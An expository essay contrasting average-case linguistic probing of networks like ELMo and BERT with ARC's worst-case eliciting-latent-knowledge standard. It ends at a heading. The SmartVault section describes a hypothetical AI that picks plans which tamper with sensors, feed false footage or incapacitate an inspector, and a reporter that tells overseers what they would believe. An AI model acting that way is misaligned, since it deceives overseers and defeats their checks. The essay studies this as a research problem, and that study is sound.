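# Worst-case truthfulness in eliciting latent knowledge and descriptive linguistic probing: two standards for a probe

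## Background: what a probe is and the two questions put to it

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from the internal state of a larger neural network, which is left unchanged. Researchers in natural language processing used probes to test whether a network trained only to translate sentences or predict words had also learned grammar. People working on AI safety later wanted a similar component that reads a network's internal state and reports what the network has inferred about the world. The two groups judge these components by different standards, and a component that does very well by one standard can be useless by the other.

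### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned during training, applies a simple nonlinear function, and produces a new list for the next layer. These numbers are called activations. The full list at one layer for one input is a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. In a language model, every word of a sentence has its own vector at every layer. The numbers are unlabeled, so a person cannot tell by looking at them that a word is a verb.

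Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the field's notation. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat y$, and $f_l(x)$ is its representation of $x$ at layer $l$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a guess $\hat z$ about some property $z$. In Belinkov's example, $f$ judges whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative, while $g$ takes the vectors inside $f$ and guesses each word's part of speech. To train $g$, a researcher needs a second dataset of words labelled with their parts of speech. Training adjusts the weights of $g$ and leaves those of $f$ frozen. Belinkov points out that the resulting score depends on the probe, the data used to train it, the original model, and the data used to train that model, so a score of, say, 87.8 does not measure $f$ alone.

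The word "probe" comes from work on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They blocked the training signal from passing from the probe into the network, so that training the probe could not change the network. They attached probes to ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and trained each probe to predict the category. The probe on the raw input got 99% of the validation images wrong, the probe after the last block of layers got 31% wrong, and the decline in between was almost perfectly steady.

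That result reflects a change in the form of the information, since a later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than an earlier one. If $X \to Y \to Z$ is a chain in which each step depends only on the step before it, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Alain and Bengio illustrate the importance of form by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but a person in danger could not interpret them in time to escape. A probe therefore measures how easily a simple model can extract a property, which is narrower than whether the property can be recovered at all. Probe scores also need careful interpretation. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits lowered a probe's error from 8%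 to 2% before the network had received any training.

Most probes take one of two forms. A linear probe computes

$$\hat z \sim \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the representation, $A$ is a matrix with one row for each possible label, and $b$ is a list of constants. Each row of $A$ turns $h$ into a single score by a weighted sum. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities. Training such a probe is a convex problem, meaning that there are no false minima for the training to get stuck in, and two researchers with the same data should arrive at the same score.

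A multilayer probe puts a further layer in between. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, it computes

$$\hat z \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h)\big),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The hidden layer allows the probe to respond to combinations, for instance to one feature only when another is absent. It also makes the probe much bigger. For a representation of 1,000 numbers and a set of 45 parts of speech, a linear probe has about 45,000 weights, and a probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million.

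A larger probe may be only slightly more accurate. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer on ELMo, a 2018 language model. The linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly, and the other labelled 97.3%. They worried that a large probe might learn the labelling task on its own instead of reading the answer from the representation, and they measured this risk with control tasks, whose random labels a probe can only memorise.

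### Where the test cases come from

A researcher splits the labelled data into a training set, which the probe learns from, and a test set, which is used to score it. A probe tested on its training examples could score perfectly just by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text with grammatical annotation, and measured their accuracy on other sentences from the same collection.

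A test is in-distribution if its examples come from the same source as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source, and the score can be very different. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes meant to detect malicious requests from a language model's activations. One probe, on Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, scored 99.6 out of 100 on held-back examples from its own source but 29.5 on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. A probe on a larger Gemma model fell from 100.0 to 16.5. The paper suggests that the probes may have learned surface patterns in the wording rather than harmfulness. The in-distribution test would not have revealed this, because those patterns were as useful on the test set as on the training set.

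### Two standards

The usual score of a probe is an average. Write $\ell$ for a loss, a number that is 0 when the probe is right and 1 when it is wrong, and $D$ for the source of the labelled examples. The average-case standard requires that the expected loss

$$R(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim D}\big[\ell\big(g(f_l(x)),\,z\big)\big]$$

be low. The network, the layer and the source are all fixed. Nobody can compute $R$ exactly, but the mean loss over a test set estimates it well, provided that the test set really comes from $D$.

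For descriptive work this is a sensible thing to want. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) contrasts probes with ordinary classifiers, which have to perform well on real-world data once somebody puts them to use. A probe has no such job. Its purpose is to quantify how easy a property is to decode from a representation, and once it has done that the researcher can throw it away. (The same paper does want probing datasets to include corner cases, much as software testers do, so even here the average over whatever text is at hand may not be enough.)

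The worst-case standard comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model, the predictor, that forecasts what a security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes a diamond and rigs the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen. If the predictor forecasts this footage correctly because it has accounted for the rigging, its internal state must represent the rigging, even though the footage doesn't show it. ARC wants to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Structurally, the reporter is a probe that also takes a question as input.

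The requirement on it is of another kind, though. Let $T$ be a method for training reporters, so that $T(M)$ is the reporter it yields for a predictor $M$. Let $\mathrm{bad}(T(M), M, x, Q)$ equal 1 if, on input $x$ and question $Q$, the reporter gives an answer $A$ although $M$ unambiguously "knows" that some other answer $A'$ is better, and 0 otherwise. Then the condition that Christiano and colleagues state in words comes to

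$$\forall M \in \mathcal{M},\ \forall x \in \mathcal{X},\ \forall Q \in \mathcal{Q}:\quad \mathrm{bad}\big(T(M), M, x, Q\big) = 0.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$, $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ are the sets of admissible predictors, inputs and questions. Training must not take much more computation than it took to train the original model, and the model must stay about as good at its original task.

ARC is strict about which predictors a training strategy must handle and lenient about which wrong answers count as failures. One of its test cases is a predictor that reasons by inference in a Bayes net, a graph of variables with probabilities linking them. Christiano and colleagues concede that real models will be messier. But such a predictor is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so "our training strategy is not allowed to fail" on it, however unlikely it may be. A failure counts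 only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. ARC sets aside questions such as whether some oddly assembled pattern of atoms is really a strawberry.

Suppose a reporter answers a million questions about camera footage and gets 100 of them wrong. Its expected loss is about 0.0001, which would be an excellent result in any probing paper. Suppose also that all 100 errors occur when someone has tampered with the camera, and that the predictor had detected the tampering each time. The method then fails ARC's standard, and it would fail with even one such error. This pattern is plausible because a reporter that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe (ARC's "human simulator") would make errors of this kind.

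The requirement that a training method work for every predictor matters as much as the requirement that it work on every input. Even a method that produced correct answers on every input to one network might fail on the next network. Experiments can therefore refute a claim that a method meets the worst-case standard but cannot establish it, which is why so much of ARC's work is theoretical. *My research methodology*, an essay by Christiano, presents this as an advantage, because an algorithm that is supposed to work in every case can be tested against simple or extreme toy cases that are easy to reason about. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, in which ARC invited outsiders to work on the problem, reports that for every training strategy ARC had thought of at the time, it could describe a case in which the model gives bad answers despite knowing better. The post adds that such cases may or may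 not come up in practice.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and tend to conflate them. Christiano and colleagues' reason is that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another.

### Truthful and honest

A friend tells you that your train leaves at 9:15, because that is what last month's timetable showed. The railway has since moved the train to 9:05, and you miss it. Your friend was honest, because she said what she believed, but what she said was false. If she had made up "9:05" to mislead you, her statement would have been true even though she was being dishonest.

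Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, make the same distinction for machines. A truthful system says only what is true, which can be checked against the world, while an honest system says only what it believes, which can be checked only by finding out what it believes. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard because it avoids the argument over what "belief" means in a machine. It also closes a loophole, since a system that gains from saying something false could pass an honesty check by coming to believe it. They consider truthfulness more demanding as well, because a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest, while an honest one may be mistaken about many things.

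Later work measures honesty and accuracy separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. Both comparisons require a way to determine what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

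ARC requires a reporter to be honest about what the predictor knows. If the predictor is mistaken about the diamond, a reporter that repeats the mistake still meets this requirement, though it would lose points on an average-case score against the true labels. A reporter attached to an ignorant predictor could be wrong half the time and still pass, so the worst-case standard is not simply a stricter version of the average-case one. ARC's standard depends on what "knows" means, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition. They work with cases so clear that they expect no dispute, such as a model that predicts the camera will show a diamond because it predicts that a thief will leave a convincing fake.

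### Two lines of work

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings, vectors that stay the same whatever sentence the word appears in. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight probed the internal states of a translation network, Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers, and the method then spread quickly. ARC published its report in December 2021 and presented it as part of a plan for "solving alignment in the worst case". The first attempts to train probes for truth on language models followed within about a year. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues answered yes-no questions from a model's activations without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still cites that method as one of the most representative of its kind.

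Alain and Bengio's probing question has a blank in it: is there any information about factor "\_\_\_" in this part of the model? With "part of speech" in the blank, it becomes the linguist's question of whether that property is encoded there. The researcher answers it by comparing the probe's answers with existing labels for the words. ARC asks whether a component's answers will match what the model knows when we cannot check them. People can label the easy cases, where they can see what happened. In the cases ARC cares about, they would be labelling from the footage of a rigged camera, so their labels could be wrong.

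## The descriptive position: probes measure what a representation encodes

Linguists use a probe to measure what a representation encodes. Nobody will act on the probe's outputs, and the annotators could determine the correct labels from the sentence alone.

An average over ordinary text suits descriptive probing because the claims being tested are about ordinary text. "The vectors at this layer separate nouns from verbs" is a generalisation about English as people write it, and one strange sentence does not refute it. Even good part-of-speech probes get two or three words in a hundred wrong on newspaper text, so under a worst-case standard every layer of every network would fail, including networks with random weights, and the results would not distinguish them. Descriptive researchers mostly want to compare one layer with another, or a trained network with an untrained one, and average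 accuracy lets them do this.

In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a Stanford NLP blog post about his own research, John Hewitt separates observational studies from constructive ones. An observational study examines a network's behaviour, for example by checking whether a language model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". This tests the network directly on the kind of prediction it makes, but doesn't show how it makes that prediction. A constructive study starts from a guess about the form in which the network stores a property, such as "a linear function of a word's vector gives its part of speech", and trains a probe of exactly that form. If the probe succeeds, the guess has some support, and the researcher also has a way to extract the property. Hewitt notes that this answers only the proxy question of whether the model encodes the property in a way that this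 particular probe can extract.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a network's word vectors contain entire parse trees. A dependency parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb or an adjective to its noun. The networks they studied had never received a tree as input or as a training target.

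Hewitt's example in the blog post is "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but it is the chef who has no food. The tree reflects this by linking "chef" directly to "was", while the path from "store" to "was" runs through "to", "ran" and "chef". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "chef" is at distance 1 from "was" and "store" is at distance 4. In the sentence itself, "store" is right next to "was" and "chef" is six words away.

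Anyone who has all the tree distances for a sentence has the tree, because two words at distance 1 are neighbours. So Hewitt and Manning looked for the distances. They did not expect to find them in the raw vectors, which have to encode many things besides syntax. Instead they trained a matrix $B$ that maps each vector $h$ to a new vector $Bh$, and measured squared distance after the mapping:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big).$$

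The matrix is the whole probe. To train it, they took sentences with known trees and adjusted $B$ to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\Big|.$$

The outer sum runs over sentences $s_\ell$ and the inner sum over pairs of words, and the matrix must be the same for every sentence. A sentence of $|s_\ell|$ words has $|s_\ell|^2$ pairs, and dividing by that number stops long sentences from dominating the sum.

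A toy case shows why it can make sense to match the tree to squared distances. Suppose $B$ sends "was" to the point $(0,0,0,0)$, "chef" to $(1,0,0,0)$, "ran" to $(1,1,0,0)$, "to" to $(1,1,1,0)$ and "store" to $(1,1,1,1)$. The squared distances from "was" are then 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are exactly the tree distances, while the plain distances are 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2. In general, squared distances reproduce the tree exactly if each link is a unit step in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Hewitt and Manning found that the squared version worked better in practice and left the reason to future work.

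For a new sentence, the probe predicts a distance for each pair of words. The researcher turns these distances into a tree by taking the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the lowest total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm for this step, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the unconnected word nearest to a connected one. In the toy case it would go from "was" to "chef" to "ran" to "to" to "store", each link having a distance of 1, and would never use the direct link from "was" to "store", which has a distance of 4. The resulting tree does not show the direction of the links. To find it, Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix so that the squared length of $Bh$ matches a word's depth in the tree. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent.

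They scored the trees by the percentage of links that agreed with the annotators' trees on test sentences from the Penn Treebank. Joining each word to the next in a chain gets 48.9% right, so a good score has to be well above that. ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, gave 26.8%. The best baseline, 59.8%, came from passing those vectors through a recurrent layer of ELMo's size with random weights. ELMo's trained first layer gave 77.0%, and the best layer of BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, gave 82.5%. The depth probe picked out the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time on BERT-large, against 64.4% on the random layer.

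The random layer matters to the argument because it mixes information from neighbouring words just as ELMo does, and the probe on top of it is the same size. If the probe could learn to parse by itself from any informative vectors, it should have done so here. But Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from the random layer were mostly simple deviations from the left-to-right chain. ELMo's trained first layer has the same capacity as the random one, so its lead of 17.2 points must come from training on text.

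Hewitt and Manning also varied how many dimensions $B$ could map into. Accuracy stopped rising beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although ELMo and BERT-large vectors have 1,024. The trees thus occupy a small part of the space, in a form that a person can state in one line. Hewitt and Manning say that a deep network probe would almost certainly parse more accurately, but they wanted to test the strict hypothesis that a single notion of distance encodes how far apart any two words are in the tree.

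More than one link in six is still wrong, even at 82.5%. Hewitt shows trees in which "the" attaches to a verb, which no real parser would do. For a tool that people relied on to parse contracts this would be disqualifying, but as a measurement of what BERT encodes it is a result, and an informative one. (Whether BERT uses these trees when it predicts words is a separate matter.)

Other researchers gave up the strict hypothesis to cover a wider range of tasks. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) put eight tasks into a common format that they called edge probing. The probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and has to label them. For example, given the vectors for "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", it has to label the role that the ice cream plays in the eating. The probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information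 it uses about context must come from the vectors.

Tenney and colleagues measured how much ELMo's context-sensitive vectors improved on its context-free ones. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false labels, context added 15.4 points for naming types of phrase and 13.6 for naming dependency relations. It added at most 4.7 for finer points of meaning, such as whether someone was aware of what they were doing. They concluded that these models encode syntax more than higher-level semantics. They also tested a version of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors, and attributed over 70% of the improvement to the learned weights. The improvement looks more modest beside a further control, which let the probe see one neighbouring word on each side without any ELMo layers and closed 72% of the gap between the context-free vectors and full ELMo.

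### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Probing a random network shows what a probe can do without learned representations, but not how much the probe contributes when the representations are good. A large enough probe trained on enough examples can learn any task from vectors that keep the words distinguishable. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure this capacity.

A control task for part-of-speech tagging randomly assigns each distinct word in the corpus one of the 45 tags, with frequent tags proportionally more likely. That tag replaces the real one wherever the word appears. If "run" is assigned "adjective", for example, it is labeled an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run", although the real annotation labels it a noun in the first and a verb in the second. Researchers then train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the new labels and score it on held-out sentences.

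Grammatical information can't help the probe on the control task. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and output the arbitrary tag it memorized for that word. It can only guess the tags of words that never appeared in training, so the highest achievable accuracy is the share of test words that did appear, plus a little from lucky guesses. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

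Hewitt and Liang built another control task for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to identify the word that a given word depends on. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, which fixes the correct answer wherever that word appears: the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. For edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores pairs of vectors. The results for ELMo's first layer were as follows.

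| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task, where the probe has to memorise random labels. A researcher who ran only the larger probe could not tell how much of its 97.3% accuracy came from ELMo. On dependency edge prediction, the larger probe scored higher on the control task than on the real one. But it also beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang infer that some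 information about syntax trees is not available to a bilinear function. They accept that one might choose a probe with a hidden layer in such a case and tune it for selectivity.

In the tuned rows, Hewitt and Liang picked settings by hand for both high accuracy and high selectivity. For parts of speech, they reduced the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which barely lowered accuracy. For edges, they penalised large weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it mostly failed to help. On part-of-speech tagging with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. A method that prevents overfitting can therefore leave a probe just as able to memorise words.

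They also found that the larger probe was better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases like "rental equipment", but often mistook singular company names ending in -s, such as "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. They hypothesize that it combined two separate signals, "looks plural" and "is a name", into one category, which the linear probe was less able to do. If so, a more expressive probe can make distinctions that are not made in the network itself.

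Selectivity also casts doubt on a standard comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scores 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, and several earlier papers had found the same ordering. But selectivity is 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the raw word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use it to predict the part of speech. A probe with one hidden layer scores 97.1% on an untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the second layer learned anything about parts of speech. Selectivity does separate them, at only 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer rely much less on word identity, and so must be using something the network learned.

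They therefore suggest amending Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers. They would rather think of probes as craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading out a property and learning the task. To them, probing is an attempt to estimate how much information a representation $R$ carries about a label $T$. The natural measure is mutual information, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$, where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once one has seen the representation. Nobody can observe $H(T \mid R)$, but any probe $q$ supplies an upper limit on it, namely its average loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ measured in bits. Therefore

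$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A bad probe makes the right-hand side too small, and a better one brings it closer to the true value, whatever the probe's size. On this view, limiting a probe to make it selective only makes the estimate worse, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train.

Then comes a result that threatens the whole enterprise. Assume that BERT never gives the same vector to words in two different contexts. This is a mild assumption, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. Processing cannot add information, and in this case it has not destroyed any either, so with $S$ for the sentence,

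$$I(T; S) = I\big(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)\big).$$

BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, which we knew before running any experiment. The same would be true of a network with random weights, as long as different sentences produced different vectors.

Both arguments are sound, but together they weaken the advice to use the biggest probe. That advice follows if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But the theorem implies that a perfect estimate would measure how informative English sentences are about their own grammar, and nothing about BERT in particular. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and say that the field should turn to "ease of extraction", which they call hard to define and leave undefined. A defender of simple probes can reply that ease was the point from the beginning. Any lossless encoding of a sentence would contain its tree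 in some form, and the structural probe's finding was that one linear map can extract the trees from BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes real tagging interesting. The ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question why anyone should want that, since people learn words partly by memorising them. On the company names ending in -s, they point out that the larger probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it should misrepresent the network less often.

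The complaint about memorising is strong for parts of speech. Their own experiments compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.61 bits. It drops to 0.39 bits with the fastText vector and 0.23 bits with BERT's, so context contributes only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish it measured 4.2% worse. BERT's vector determines the word, so it can't truly contain less information than fastText's, and the shortfall reflects the limits of probes trained on finite data. On labels for dependency relations, BERT was ahead in every language, though by at most 12%, in English. Most words hardly vary in their part of speech, so a probe that could not remember words would miss most of the information about tags.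 Since Hewitt and Liang's clearest results come from tagging, this is a fair reason not to rely on tagging alone.

### Measuring effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from a representation by the length of a message. Alice has the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With a probe that predicts the labels well, she can use short codes for the likely ones. If the probe gives a label probability $p$, sending it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label predicted at 50% takes 1 bit and one predicted at 99% takes about 0.014.

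Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, which means that the probe has a price too. One of their two methods, the online code, charges for it indirectly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the kind of probe, its starting weights and the training procedure, and they cut the data into blocks ending at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first block without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. (For 45 tags that is about 5.5 bits.) Both of them then train a probe on this block. They end up with identical probes, because everything about the training is the same, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on all the data sent so far and go on until Bob has every label. The total is

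$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

where $q_i(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples gives to the correct label of example $j$. The inner sum is the cost of one block. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%. A regularity that a probe can pick up from a few hundred sentences makes nearly the whole message cheap. Arbitrary tags stay expensive for much longer, because every new word brings a tag that no earlier example could have predicted.

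Voita and Titov tested code length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, deliberately using a low-selectivity probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. On the first layer, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. They repeated the test on the context-free vectors with ten different probe sizes and shapes. Accuracy was higher on the random task for eight of them, while code length ranked the two tasks correctly for all ten.

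Their other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that do not save enough bits to justify encoding them. It gave code lengths similar to those of the online code, and the size of the remaining probe also indicates how much effort the task takes. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's later layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for real tags but kept 272 and 260 for random tags. Description length also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. With ELMo's upper layers randomised, tagging accuracy on another dataset fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 kilobits to 294.

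The better ELMo layer for parts of speech depends on whether one measures selectivity or description length. Selectivity is higher on the second layer, but the real tags have a shorter code on the first, at 96 kilobits against 115. These results are compatible because selectivity rises when accuracy on the control task falls by more than accuracy on the real task. From the first layer to the second, the linear probe loses 6.0 points on the control task and 0.6 on the real task, because word identities become harder to read while parts of speech become no easier. High selectivity is therefore evidence that a probe's accuracy owes little to memorised words, but not that the network encodes the property well.

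Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found the same dependence with a different method. They replaced the separate probe with a trained prefix, a run of artificial word vectors placed before the sentence so that GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, would itself output the part of speech. With GPT-2's weights reset to random values, this method got 13.14% of tags right, barely more than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), while a conventional probe with hidden layers got 47.89%. By that test, prompting learns hardly anything on its own. But on the trained network it scored 74.48% on a control task, which gave it a selectivity of 19.80, the lowest of the three methods they compared; a linear probe's was 40.81.

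To resolve the contradiction, they also ran the control task on the random network. Accuracy fell from 74.48% on the trained network to 7.66% on the random one for prompting, from 69.58% to 45.71% for the probe with hidden layers, and from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear probe. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, it should have stayed about the same. But a probe can memorise a word's arbitrary tag only if it can identify the word from the vectors, and training makes words easier to identify. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. It is still useful for comparing probes on the same vectors, as Hewitt and Liang did in their main experiment, but comparing networks with it requires more care.

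### Current use

Researchers still use these tools, usually several at once. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) studied seven language models on Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. They chose a probe with one hidden layer of 50 units as a compromise between the arguments for simple and for complex probes, and built a control task from an existing tagged corpus in these languages. Selectivity was positive at every layer for every language except Igbo. It was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and dipped slightly at the end. Nguni-XLMR, a model adapted to isiXhosa and three related languages, had the best probe results on isiXhosa. An average supports conclusions like these well, about where in a network information is easiest to reach and how extra training on a language affects it.

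Researchers now use the structural probe to test linguistic theories. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses it to study phases, which in Chomskyan syntax are chunks that a speaker's grammar completes one at a time. The researchers trained Hewitt and Manning's probe, with 64 dimensions, on ordinary dependency trees at every layer of several language models. They then measured the probe's distance between chosen words in specially written sentences, and used a regression to estimate how much that distance changes between constructions, such as bare and infinitival ones. The dependency trees calibrate the probe, which is then used to test a hypothesis that goes beyond them.

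Researchers have not applied control tasks to every kind of label. Aduah and Meyer could not use one for sorting news articles by topic, because a control task gives each word a fixed random label and a topic belongs to a whole text. They used an untrained network as the baseline instead. For labelling the names of people and places, they subtracted the score each model got with randomised weights, because a name can span several words and they saw no obvious way to extend the random labels to such names. Truth is also a property of whole statements, so a control task for it would need a different design.

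## The worst-case position: a reporter must be honest whatever the model has learned

A linguist can discard a probe after taking a measurement, but ARC wants a reporter that people keep using, because its answers would help them decide whether to let a powerful AI system carry out a plan. The diamond and the rigged camera come from the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that Christiano and colleagues use to develop the problem.

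### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators (the devices that act on the room) can work together in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators against a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them.

That system relies on the predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far, $v$, and a possible sequence of actions, $a$. It outputs the footage $\hat v'(v,a)$ that it expects the camera to show if the SmartVault takes those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge whether they look good. Another model learns to predict these judgments, which gives every video a rating $J$. The SmartVault then searches through the possible action sequences, in the simplest version by trying them all, and carries out

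$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; J\big(\hat v'(v,a)\big),$$

the sequence whose predicted footage has the highest rating.

The formula does not include the diamond itself, so a sequence that stops the thief gets a high rating, but so does one that lets the thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or one that feeds the camera a false picture. The predictor can be working perfectly in all these cases, since it correctly forecasts what the camera will show. The problem is selecting plans by their footage when some are too complicated for a person to follow.

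Christiano and colleagues favour adding independent sensors, such as more cameras that watch each other, but do not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the sensors at once, and the owner would have to keep adding more to keep up with their own security system. Sending an inspector has the same problem, because an inspector who writes a report is one more sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. People could also refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody understands, but such systems may be so effective that somebody builds them anyway.

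Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor questions. If an evaluator could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" about each predicted future and get an honest answer, the evaluator could reject every plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the theft worked or the rest of the predictor's internal state. The search could remain as powerful as before, and tampering would no longer help a plan get chosen.

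### The baseline strategy

In a simplified picture, which real networks need not match, the predictor first works out what is happening and then turns the result into a video. The reporter is a second output branch, or "head", that shares the first step but produces answers instead of a video.

The simplest way to train it is to use cases that people can judge. A weak AI operates the SmartVault, so that anyone who looks at the video and the actions can tell what happened. It may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that are extremely obvious. People ask questions that they are confident they can answer, and they score the reporter's replies. If $v'$ is the later footage, $z$ the predictor's internal state and $r(Q,z)$ the reporter's answer to question $Q$, training minimises

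$$L(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell_H\big(v,\,a,\,v',\,Q,\;r(Q,z)\big)\,\big],$$

where $\ell_H$ is the penalty that a person gives the answer, with 0 for a good one. The person sees $v$, $a$ and $v'$, but never $z$.

People would then use the trained reporter on plans they cannot follow, hoping it will still be honest. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already had to understand the situation, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. But they want to know whether the strategy could produce a reporter that answers questions some other way.

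### Two models of the same room

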